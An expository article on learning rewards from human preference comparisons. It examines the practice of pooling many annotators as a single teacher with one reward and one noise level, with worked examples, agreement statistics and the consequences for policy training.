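# Learning a reward from preference comparisons when many teachers are treated as one

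## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and where the single teacher comes in

Reward learning from preference comparisons trains an AI system using people's choices. A person compares two things the system has done, such as two answers to the same question or two short clips of a robot moving, and picks the better one. A program uses many such choices to estimate a numerical score for each alternative, and the system is then trained further to behave in ways that score highly. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers commonly use it to turn a model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests.

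A preference comparison is a question that shows a teacher two alternatives and records which one they choose. In this literature, a teacher is anyone who answers such questions, and an annotator is a teacher whom a developer hires to label a language model's outputs. A reward model is a function, nowadays a neural network, that takes an alternative and returns a single number, its score. A policy is the system's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each thing the system might do in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the possible actions are the possible responses, and the policy is the model itself.

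Reinforcement learning needs a reward to maximise. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but many other tasks have no obvious equivalent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Nobody knows how to write the reward for these tasks as a function of a robot's sensors, and a robot given a simple substitute tends to maximise it without doing the task as intended. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) mentions an experiment in which machine learning experts struggled to write an objective for walking on two legs. People can demonstrate some tasks instead. They cannot easily demonstrate how a body unlike their own should move, but they can usually recognise when it moves well.

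People also find it easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores on a scale. Comparisons require little human effort if a fitted model replaces the person's judgment most of the time. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

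### From choices to scores

People make mistakes, so the usual model of a teacher gives a probability for each answer. The Boltzmann rule puts the chance of choosing alternative i over alternative j at

P(i over j) = σ(β(r(i) − r(j))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(i) is how much the teacher values i, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The teacher's rationality, β, is how reliably they pick the alternative they value more. A teacher with β = 0 answers at random. If the two alternatives differ in value by 1, a teacher with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a teacher with β = 3 does so 95% of the time. A wider gap in value has the same effect as a larger β, which matches the common experience that people make more errors on close calls. With β = 1 the rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons.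 Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

Fitting a reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss,

L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

with one term for every answer in the data. A term is close to zero when the model already gave the recorded answer a high probability, and large when the model was confident of the opposite. During training each answer pushes the score of the chosen alternative up and that of the rejected one down, by an amount proportional to the probability that the model had given to the other answer. If the score is a weighted sum of known features, the fit is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two alternatives' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning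 from Human Feedback*, point out. For language models, developers take a trained model, remove its last layer and put in its place one that outputs a single number. The network can then score responses that nobody has ever compared.

The loss contains the alternatives and the choice. No symbol in it stands for the person who chose.

### A fit with three items

Suppose that annotators compare three answers to one prompt, A, B and C, and that each pair comes up 300 times.

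| Pair | Choices of the first item | Share | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 200 of 300 | 66.7% | 0.69 |
| B against C | 200 of 300 | 66.7% | 0.69 |
| A against C | 240 of 300 | 80.0% | 1.39 |

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the share divided by one minus the share, so odds of 2 to 1 become 0.69 and odds of 4 to 1 become 1.39. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds equal the difference between the two scores. If C's score is 0, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.39. The three shares fit exactly because, apart from rounding, 0.69 and 0.69 add up to 1.39. Adding the same constant to all three scores doesn't change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. A common convention centres the scores at zero, which gives 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C.

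Real counts rarely fit a set of scores exactly. If annotators had chosen A over C only 200 times, no three scores could reproduce all three shares. The fitted scores would then make each item's predicted total of wins equal its actual total, which here requires a gap of 0.47 between neighbours. These scores predict 61.5% for A over B and for B over C, and 71.8% for A over C. Each prediction is off by about five percentage points, although A's predicted total matches its actual 400 wins.

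### Why practice sets β to 1

The fit recovers only the product β(r(i) − r(j)). The scores 1.39, 0.69 and 0 with β = 1 give the same probabilities as 0.69, 0.35 and 0 with β = 2, or 2.77, 1.39 and 0 with β = 0.5. The loss is therefore the same for all three, and more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them. A teacher who cares little and answers carefully produces the same data as one who cares a great deal and answers sloppily. Practitioners therefore set β to 1 and let the scores absorb it. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023; final version 2026) states this as a theorem. A teacher's answers on one pair determine β only up to a factor that depends on the gap in value between the two items, so computing β itself requires knowing that gap from another source.

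For one teacher, setting β to 1 only chooses a unit, like metres or feet. For several teachers, it also assumes that they all have the same β, which we can test with data. If two teachers assign the same values to A and C and choose between them many times, dividing the first teacher's log odds by the second's cancels the unknown gap in value and leaves the ratio of their β values, which should be 1 if the assumption holds. Barnett and colleagues drop this convention and give each teacher their own β, which their method takes as known.

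### From reward to policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to produce responses that score well. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response generated by the policy π, and E is the average over prompts and responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy gives high probability to responses that were unlikely under the old policy, π_ref. The weight λ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Many papers call this weight β, which is easy to confuse with the β used for a teacher's rationality.

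Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. To show the effect of weakening the penalty, they trained summarising policies against the same reward model with different values of λ and had annotators judge the results. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the predicted scores kept rising while the annotators' verdicts got worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Training steers the policy towards outputs that the fitted reward overrates, which enlarges the effect of any error in that reward. This is one reason why errors from a wrong model of the teachers deserve attention.

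The objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r(x, y)/λ) and rescales the results so they sum to one. If the reference policy produces each of the three answers above a third of the time, the trained policy gives A 57%, B 29% and C 14% with λ = 1, and 76%, 19% and 5% with λ = 0.5. As λ approaches zero, A's probability approaches 100%. Because the fitted scores already contain β, the policy depends on β and λ only through the ratio β/λ. A developer with a single teacher can therefore correct for a wrong guess at β by adjusting λ, but no single λ can do this for a crowd whose members differ in β.

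Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the reward as λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted, and DPO puts what remains into the cross-entropy loss. This still fits a Bradley-Terry model to pooled answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO still has the problem of combining different people's preferences, because it changes how the reward is represented but does not settle whose preferences count.

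### Three claims in one assumption

A model that treated teachers as individuals would let the reward r vary by teacher and the rationality β vary by teacher and question. The probability that teacher t chooses i over j on question q would be σ(β(t, q) · (r(t, i) − r(t, j))). The standard loss removes t and q from this expression, which requires three assumptions.

1. All teachers share one reward. This fails when two careful annotators want different things, say a short answer and a thorough one. Neither is making a mistake.
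2. All teachers have the same β. This fails when they want the same thing but one reads both responses to the end and the other clicks through.
3. β is the same for every question. This fails when an annotator judges cooking advice well and guesses at tax law, and it can fail with only one teacher in the data.

Researchers have relaxed these claims one at a time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person its own reward and keeps the plain Bradley-Terry rule, with no β, for everyone. Freedman and colleagues instead assume that teachers share one reward but differ in β. Christiano and colleagues made a smaller change. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people still sometimes err when one alternative is far better. But they used the same 10% for every contractor and every question, so their method still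 relied on all three claims.

The pooled count can look the same whichever claim fails. In the earlier example, A was chosen over B 200 times out of 300. If each answer came from a different person, identical teachers with a score gap of 0.69 would produce this count on average. So would 200 people who firmly prefer A and 100 who firmly prefer B. The count would also be the same if all 300 people preferred A, but only 100 paid attention and always chose it while the other 200 guessed and split evenly. If A and B are two styles of answer that annotators compare on 300 different prompts, the same count arises when everyone prefers style A but sees the difference on only 100 prompts and guesses on the rest. The fitted gap is 0.69 in every case, but in the second case it reflects how many people prefer each answer, and in the third it reflects a strong preference diluted by guessing.

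The standard model can also be derived from a population of annotators who disagree, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) show in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They assume that each response has one true utility, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to it and then answers without any randomness. If the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows the standard logistic distribution for all prompts and responses, the pooled answers obey the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Pooling therefore doesn't require the assumption that annotators are identical, only that their differences behave like noise around a common value, with the same spread on every question. This condition fails when annotators split into two camps over what a good answer is, or when some questions divide people far more than others.

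All of this assumes that a teacher has a preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers come from people who formed a view only because the question required one, and that one should assess how well formed a preference is before deciding how to combine it with others. The nearest equivalent in the Boltzmann model is a β close to zero on that question, which again contradicts the third claim.

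### How the assumption came into use

Christiano and colleagues wrote their loss for a single teacher, "the human", although contractors supplied most of the answers. On most of the Atari games they tried, human feedback did about as well as simulated feedback or slightly worse, and they listed inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same training run as one possible reason.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their annotators picked the best of four continuations, and the loss was the natural extension of Bradley-Terry to four options. The researchers noted that such questions have no unambiguous right answer and that even people who understand the task the same way disagree. To measure agreement, they sent 5% of the questions to five annotators each.

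Stiennon and colleagues were aiming for something close to a single teacher. They defined a good summary as one they judged good, and hired annotators because they did not have time to make all the comparisons themselves. They trained the annotators to agree with them and monitored that agreement throughout. In such a project, one reward for everybody is the goal, so departures from it count as error.

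That justification weakens as the range of tasks grows. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to judge responses to almost anything that customers might ask, and fitted one reward model to the results. They interpreted the difference in reward between two responses as the log odds that "a human labeler" would prefer one to the other, without specifying which labeler. They did generally tell annotators to skip questions they lacked the expertise to judge, which bears on the third claim. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues let crowdworkers apply their own ideas of helpful and harmful, and selected them by how well they wrote, without filtering on agreement. They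 hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. At one stage, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. The interface also recorded the strength of each preference. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

There were also practical reasons to treat the annotators as a single teacher. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so disagreement could not be observed. Each annotator ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt, all from the same person. Sun and colleagues note that a response in a reward-modelling dataset typically appears in only one comparison. On one public leaderboard that ranks language models by people's votes, by contrast, 130 models were compared more than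 1.7 million times, so each took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. A standard record holds a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Once a team has discarded the column that says who answered, nobody can fit a separate reward or β for each person, so the simple loss looks like the only one available. It is also easy to optimise, and it works well enough that Ouyang and colleagues' annotators clearly preferred the trained models to the originals.

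It is harder to document how common the assumption still is. Freedman and colleagues write that "almost all deployed systems still rely on a single-teacher assumption", meaning that they treat all feedback as coming from one canonical teacher with fixed noise properties. They cite papers by Stiennon, Bai and Ouyang and their colleagues, which kept the assumption even though annotators and researchers disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons. Three papers from 2020 to 2022 are weak evidence for "almost all" systems in 2026, but recent descriptions of the standard method support the claim for published practice. The primer in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) still presents one reward, fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss to comparisons from a whole population of annotators. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a correction for each rater, describes the usual pipeline as pooling many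 annotators into one likelihood, and warns that the result fits an average rater who may match no actual person.

Ouyang and colleagues themselves wrote that when contractors disagree, a single model is unlikely to suit all of them, and that the average preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a text mostly affects a minority group. They suggested having several people label the same examples to find out where they disagree.

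## Checking whether the teachers behave like one person

To test the single-teacher assumption, a team needs some questions that several people have answered and some that one person has answered twice. Few preference datasets contain both, because each extra answer to an old question means one fewer answer to a new one. As a compromise, Stiennon and colleagues gave most comparisons to only one annotator each, but drew 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool. A team with both kinds of data can compare people with one another and with their own earlier answers. It can also compare agreement across topics and groups, and compare the crowd with experts or the researchers.

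### Several people on the same pair

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two people who saw the same pair chose the same alternative. Coin tossing would give 50%, and 73% is typical of published preference data. The rate alone doesn't show whether the teachers resemble one another, even if 73% looks like decent but imperfect agreement about what is better.

Suppose everyone prefers A to B and picks A 84% of the time. Two people then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of people prefer A and 16% prefer B. Two people drawn at random again agree 73% of the time. A crowd in which 68% always pick A and the rest guess gives the same result.

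| Crowd | A's share of answers | Two people agree | One person gives the same answer twice | One person picks B twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 84% of the time | 84% | 73% | 73% | 3% |
| 68% always pick A, 32% guess | 84% | 73% | 84% | 8% |
| 84% always pick A, 16% always pick B | 84% | 73% | 100% | 16% |

Asking more annotators about the pair doesn't distinguish the three crowds, because when each person answers once, the answers follow the same distribution in every row. Taking a majority vote doesn't distinguish them either. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer from three annotators, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, which they read as a sign that combining answers gives more reliable labels. In the example, a majority vote of three people raises agreement with a fourth from 73% to 79% in every row, including the last, where the minority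 has made no mistake.

Knowing who gave each answer helps if the same people judge many of the same comparisons. If everyone is equally noisy, any two annotators agree about 73% of the time in the long run. If the same people keep taking the minority side, some pairs of annotators almost always agree and others almost never do. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) develops a statistical version of this check, which splits the variation in labels into the difficulty of the item, each annotator's habits, and the tendency of particular annotators to side with each other. In its case study, stable personal tendencies and alignments stood out, and ambiguous items alone could not explain the disagreement.

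An average over questions can also hide differences in difficulty. If annotators are unanimous on 46 of every 100 questions and toss coins on the other 54, the overall agreement rate is again 73%. These annotators share one reward, but their β varies by question. Extra annotators help reveal this variation. With four per question, two-against-two splits occur on 20% of questions, compared with 11% when every annotator picks the better answer 84% of the time on every question.

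Many papers report a chance-corrected measure alongside the raw agreement rate. Cohen's κ is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is the rate two people would reach by answering independently at their usual frequencies. If the alternatives appear in random order, expected agreement is about 50%, so an observed agreement of 73% gives a κ of 0.46. Krippendorff's α also works for ordered scales and for annotators who have not all seen the same items. These measures can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checking 200 controlled pairs agreed 99.5% of the time with a κ of zero. This happens when one annotator gives the same answer throughout and the other departs from it once. Their agreement on the usual answer doesn't show whether they could agree on the exceptions.

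An agreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how the study treated ties. Stiennon and colleagues dropped every comparison on which either person was indifferent. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares research ideas, kept ties, and its human judges gave exactly the same verdict only 44% of the time. Many of the mismatches between its human and language-model judges involved a tie on one side, and few were outright reversals. *TaP* (2025) also allowed ties and reports agreement close to 80% among people on 300 response pairs.

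### The same person on the same pair

Let p be the probability that a given teacher picks A over B, and let it vary between teachers. If answers are independent, then on any one question

self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 · Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of p across teachers. The difference is zero when all teachers answer alike, and 27 percentage points in the crowd with two firm camps. It is 11 points in the crowd where some people guess, so a positive difference shows that teachers are not interchangeable but leaves open whether they differ in β or in what they want. The individual records can settle that. Guessers contradict themselves on many questions, while people with a different taste repeat their minority answers. (For data without repeats, the r² statistic of distributional preference learning estimates how much the fitted scores depend on something unrecorded.)

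Preference comparisons are rarely repeated, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small set of repeats. Ten people who had chosen between chatbot answers to their own past queries judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first rated one answer much better and 59% when they had rated it slightly better, which fits the Boltzmann rule's prediction that people choose less consistently when the options are closer in value. If a teacher picks their own favourite equally often on every question, self-agreement of 68% means they pick it 80% of the time, so no reward model could predict their individual answers with more than 80% accuracy.

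With 75 cases, the study's margin of error is at least 11 points. The study also can't show how often people agree with each other, because each person judged their own queries and no two people answered the same question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measures both self-consistency and agreement between people, but for a different task, rating the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When annotators rated a pair again after a long delay, every rating fell within one point of the original. Two different annotators' ratings of overall similarity were within one point of each other only 78% of the time. These annotators evidently differed from one another in stable ways, although judging similarity is not the same as stating a preference.

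That study also reversed the order of the responses on the second showing, which is worth copying. A person who always clicks the left-hand response will agree with themselves every time if the order stays fixed, but never if it is reversed.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, in another session where possible and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five annotators each label 2,000 items at $0.50 per label, so repeating 5% adds 500 labels, or $250, to a $5,000 budget. They also set a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats for estimating one person's consistency, but that gives an imprecise estimate when each choice has only two options. If true self-agreement is 73%, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way with 20 repeats and about 4 with all 500 pooled.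 A small budget is therefore enough to check whether the group behaves like one person, but not to rank its members.

### What repeats miss

People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which inflates self-agreement. Fatigue lowers it, because a tired annotator can contradict an earlier answer without having changed their mind. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) shows how to look for fatigue by comparing earlier and later batches of work. Annotators labelled the sentiment of political text in Setswana, and in every batch they disagreed most often over whether a passage was negative or neutral. In the later batches, agreement fell because they began to confuse all the labels, and at least one annotator gave longer runs of the same label. The paper attributes the steady confusion to indirect political language and the late decline to a fault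 in the annotation process.

Ambiguous instructions are harder to catch. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can answer every repeated question consistently. Their disagreement then looks like a difference in values, although a clearer instruction might resolve it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria. Repeating a question exactly also can't show how much the answer depends on its wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in one-sixth of cases.

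### Agreement across topics, groups and time

Agreement that varies by topic is evidence against a fixed β. Stiennon and colleagues found agreement rates from about 65%, for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. Part of that range came from the difficulty of the comparisons, since agreement among the researchers themselves ran from 65% on the hardest to 80% on the easiest. Low agreement on a topic may mean that people are guessing or that they want different things, so it makes sense to spread the repeats over topics too.

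Ouyang and colleagues compare groups of annotators with a test that doesn't require them to answer the same questions. They split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four, and predicted the answers of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, against 72.4% on annotators in the training groups. The small drop suggests that the reward model was not merely learning the habits of particular annotators. But if each group contains a similar mixture of two camps, the model will predict a new group about as well as an old one while serving one camp badly. The test is more informative when the groups are divided by a suspected source of disagreement, such as profession or country.

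Obvious traits may not be the right ones to check when comparing teachers. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether demographic, political and psychological characteristics predicted how inconsistent an annotator was, and found little or no effect.

A crowd's standards can also change while it works. In most batches, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a summary from an early model and a human-written reference, and tracked how often annotators preferred each. The rates stayed roughly constant; a steady shift would have meant that standards were drifting.

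### Comparing the crowd with the researchers

The 23% to 37% disagreement between annotators and researchers that Freedman and colleagues cite comes from three papers that measured different things.

| Study | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with researchers, summaries from one model | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another, same summaries | 73% |
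| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with one another, training data | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who produced the training data, with one another | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who produced none of it, with one another | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers, about 320 comparisons | 63% |

The ends of the range match Stiennon's 77% and Bai's 63%. Ouyang's figures imply similar rates of disagreement, but they don't fit that description because they compare annotators only with other annotators.

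Bai and colleagues suspected that the 320 comparisons behind their low figure were a poor sample, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. In Stiennon's data, the researchers agreed with annotators at least as often as with each other, so those agreement rates give no evidence that the annotators judged differently from the researchers.

The researchers in Stiennon's project reached about 95% agreement on comparisons they had discussed. So much of their initial disagreement came from problems that discussion could fix, such as an overlooked detail or an unclear criterion, though some researchers may have given way to a colleague.

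### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of single prompts, flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency without repeated questions, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. They then simulated panels of five and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Using only annotators below the median variance ratio changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only those above it changed 11.

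Annotators with low ratios also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency doesn't cancel out but makes the crowd's verdict more permissive. The gap could also arise because prompts on one theme can differ widely in how harmful they are. An annotator who separates a mild question about self-harm from a dangerous one will then score as less consistent than one who rates the whole theme near 100. The experiment shows that verdicts from panels of five depend heavily on who sits on them, but it doesn't show that the excluded annotators were wrong. The researchers say it remains open whether such filtering improves a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues tried a related step, leaving out annotators who agreed poorly with others, and found that it did not help.

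### Error, missing instructions or legitimate difference

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes calling differences between plausible answers "variation", because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right. It reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotator, and separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation.

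Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, make the strongest empirical case that some differences in preference data are legitimate. They studied MultiPref, which has about 10,000 response pairs and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. Leaving aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators favoured opposite responses on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures aren't directly comparable to a 27% disagreement rate between two people, because a larger group has more chances to split. In the crowd where everyone picks A 84% of the time, about half of all groups of four would include at least one person who picks B.

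The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and underspecified requests in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or weighed differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes. Their evidence shows that the disputed pairs usually differed in ways that could appeal to different tastes. But without repeated judgments of the same pairs, it can't show that the annotators who chose the longer answer would choose it again.

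Asking people to reconsider their labels gives a more direct test. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their labels, then reviewed their own explanations and those of their peers. Agreement (Krippendorff's α) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they rejected some of their own labels, and to 0.69 after peer review. Many of the original disagreements came from mistakes, but some remained after the review. The same procedure would suit a sample of disputed preference pairs.

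Whether a difference between annotators counts as a fault also depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, annotators should answer as the system's designers would. Under evidence, they give the designers new information, which may be a fact or a community's opinion. Under authority, they decide on behalf of a population, and their answers count because they represent it.

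Comparing annotators' answers with the designers' own is a suitable check when annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgments. Comparing annotators with one another is suitable both in that case and when they provide evidence about facts, because they then have something to converge on. Coyne advises against both checks when annotators speak for a community or exercise authority, since a representative panel should reproduce the population's differences.

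Coyne classes the work of Ouyang and colleagues and of Stiennon and colleagues as extension, because both teams wrote that they were training models towards their own judgments. Coyne classes the work of Bai and colleagues as evidence, because they left the criteria to their crowdworkers. On this reading, the 23% disagreement in Stiennon's data is a shortfall from the researchers' standard, while the 37% in Bai's may partly be information that the researchers lacked. Real projects blur the roles. For example, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to make outputs "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying by whose standard. Coyne suggests that instructions like these may partly explain low agreement across the field.

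Self-agreement is still worth measuring whether a teacher serves as a stand-in, a witness or a representative, because a teacher who would have given the opposite answer the next day is of little use in any of these roles. Self-agreement need not be perfect. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible.

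### Whether the data allow these checks

Anyone using a public dataset can measure agreement between annotators only from the data its publishers kept. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recounts that the first release of HelpSteer2 gave only the annotators' mean scores, and that a later update added the individual annotations. Zhang and colleagues released individual annotations for both of the datasets they studied, and note that the original HelpSteer2 release had left out examples with high disagreement. Measuring agreement on the filtered data would have made the annotators seem more alike than they were.

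Overlap between annotators is uneven in other datasets. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) required at least two independent judgments of every response and used four datasets. One originally had a single annotator for most comparisons, and another used votes from several reward models instead of people.

A dataset can list individual answers to each question without showing which ones came from the same person. That is enough to calculate agreement, but not to find groups of people who consistently answer alike or to compare one person's repeated answers to the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms because both link ratings to the people who gave them. They observe that in more widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

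When the teachers are ordinary users, the checks may be impossible to run. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) considers chatbots that occasionally show a user two replies and ask which is better. The platform doesn't choose the question and can't require a second answer, and having an expert review every exchange would cost too much. The only evidence of how carefully a user answered is therefore the pattern of their choices.

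## What goes wrong when teachers share a goal but differ in reliability

Barnett and colleagues attribute differences in teachers' reliability, β, to expertise, focus and intelligence. If teachers share one reward and differ only in β, every disagreement comes from somebody's mistake. Random errors average out in a large enough dataset, but a mixture of careful and careless people doesn't answer like one moderately careful person, and collecting more answers doesn't remove that difference.

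### An average of logistic curves

Let d = r(i) − r(j) be the gap in value between two items, and let w(t) be the share of the answers on this pair that come from teacher t. The pooled chance of choosing i is then

P(i over j) = Σ w(t) · σ(β(t) · d),

with one term for each teacher. Each σ(β(t) · d) is an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% at d = 0 and climbs more steeply for a larger β. The Bradley-Terry fit converts the average of these curves back into a gap by taking its log odds. If all teachers had the average β, the fitted gap would be that average times d. A mixed crowd always gives a smaller gap, because on clear calls a careful teacher is already close to 100% and has no room to make up for a careless one's mistakes.

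Suppose half the teachers have β = 4 and half have β = 0, and each question goes to a random teacher, so every pair gets the same mixture.

| True gap | Careful half picks the better item | Whole crowd picks it | Fitted gap | Fitted gap if everyone had β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 54.9% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 69.0% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 74.1% | 1.05 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 75.0% | 1.10 | 4.00 |

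The fit estimates a true reward gap of 1 as 1.05 and a true gap of 2 as 1.10. Only the ratio between the gaps matters, since the unit of reward is arbitrary. The second gap is really twice the first, but the fit makes it only 4% larger.

When two items are close in reward, the pooled teachers behave like a single teacher with the average β. When the items are far apart, nearly all the mistakes come from the least reliable teachers, so the fitted gap grows only at the rate set by their β. If a share g of the teachers guess at random, the better item wins at most 1 − g/2 of the comparisons, which caps the fitted gap at ln((2 − g)/g), however far apart the items really are. The cap is 2.94 if one teacher in ten guesses and 1.10 if half do. Christiano and colleagues' model assumes a 10% chance of a random answer, which corrects for the cap only if that share is right. If half the teachers guess,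 this correction would raise the cap from 1.10 to only 1.25.

The crowd's log odds also don't add up. If A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, the crowd's log odds are 1.05 for A over B and 1.05 for B over C. The Bradley-Terry model requires their sum, 2.10, for A over C, but the crowd's log odds are only 1.10. When all three pairs come up equally often, the fitted gap between neighbours is 0.74. The fitted model therefore predicts that A beats B 68% of the time, when the true figure is 74%, and that A beats C 81% of the time, when the true figure is 75%. A team can look for this pattern without knowing who answered, by checking whether the model's predictions are too close to 50% on close pairs and too far from 50% on distant ones. A split in tastes can produce the same pattern, so finding it doesn't prove that some teachers are careless.

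### When the order survives

As long as no β is negative and at least one is positive, the pooled probability is above 50% exactly when d is above zero, and it rises with d. The more valuable of two items therefore tends to win more than half of their comparisons, and to do better against any third item. If every pair is compared equally often, the better item also tends to win more comparisons in total, and the Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by total wins. So with enough answers, the fitted order matches the true order, even if most teachers are guessing.

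Randomly assigning teachers can still produce a wrong ranking when some pairs are never compared. Take four items A, B, C and D, worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the same half-guessing crowd, but compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. With D's score fixed at 0, the fit gives C 1.05, B 2.10 and A 1.10, so B ranks above A. No single step can exceed 1.10, so the two small steps from D to B add up to more than the one large step from D to A. Language-model datasets resemble this sparse case more than the balanced one, because a typical response appears in only one comparison and the reward model connects it to other responses through shared features.

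### Why the gaps matter

A system that generates several responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score needs only the order of the scores. Training a policy also uses the size of the gaps between scores. Under the penalised objective, a gap of s between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by exp(s/λ).

Suppose there are two prompts, each with two responses that the reference policy produces equally often. The better response's true reward is higher by 1 on the first prompt and by 2 on the second. With λ = 1, training on the true rewards would raise the better response to 73% on the first prompt and 88% on the second. Training on the fitted rewards gives 74% and 75%. Lowering λ to 0.55 raises the second figure to 88%, but it also raises the first to 87%. No value of λ gives the correct percentages on both prompts, and the policy moves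 about as far from the reference for a small improvement as for a large one.

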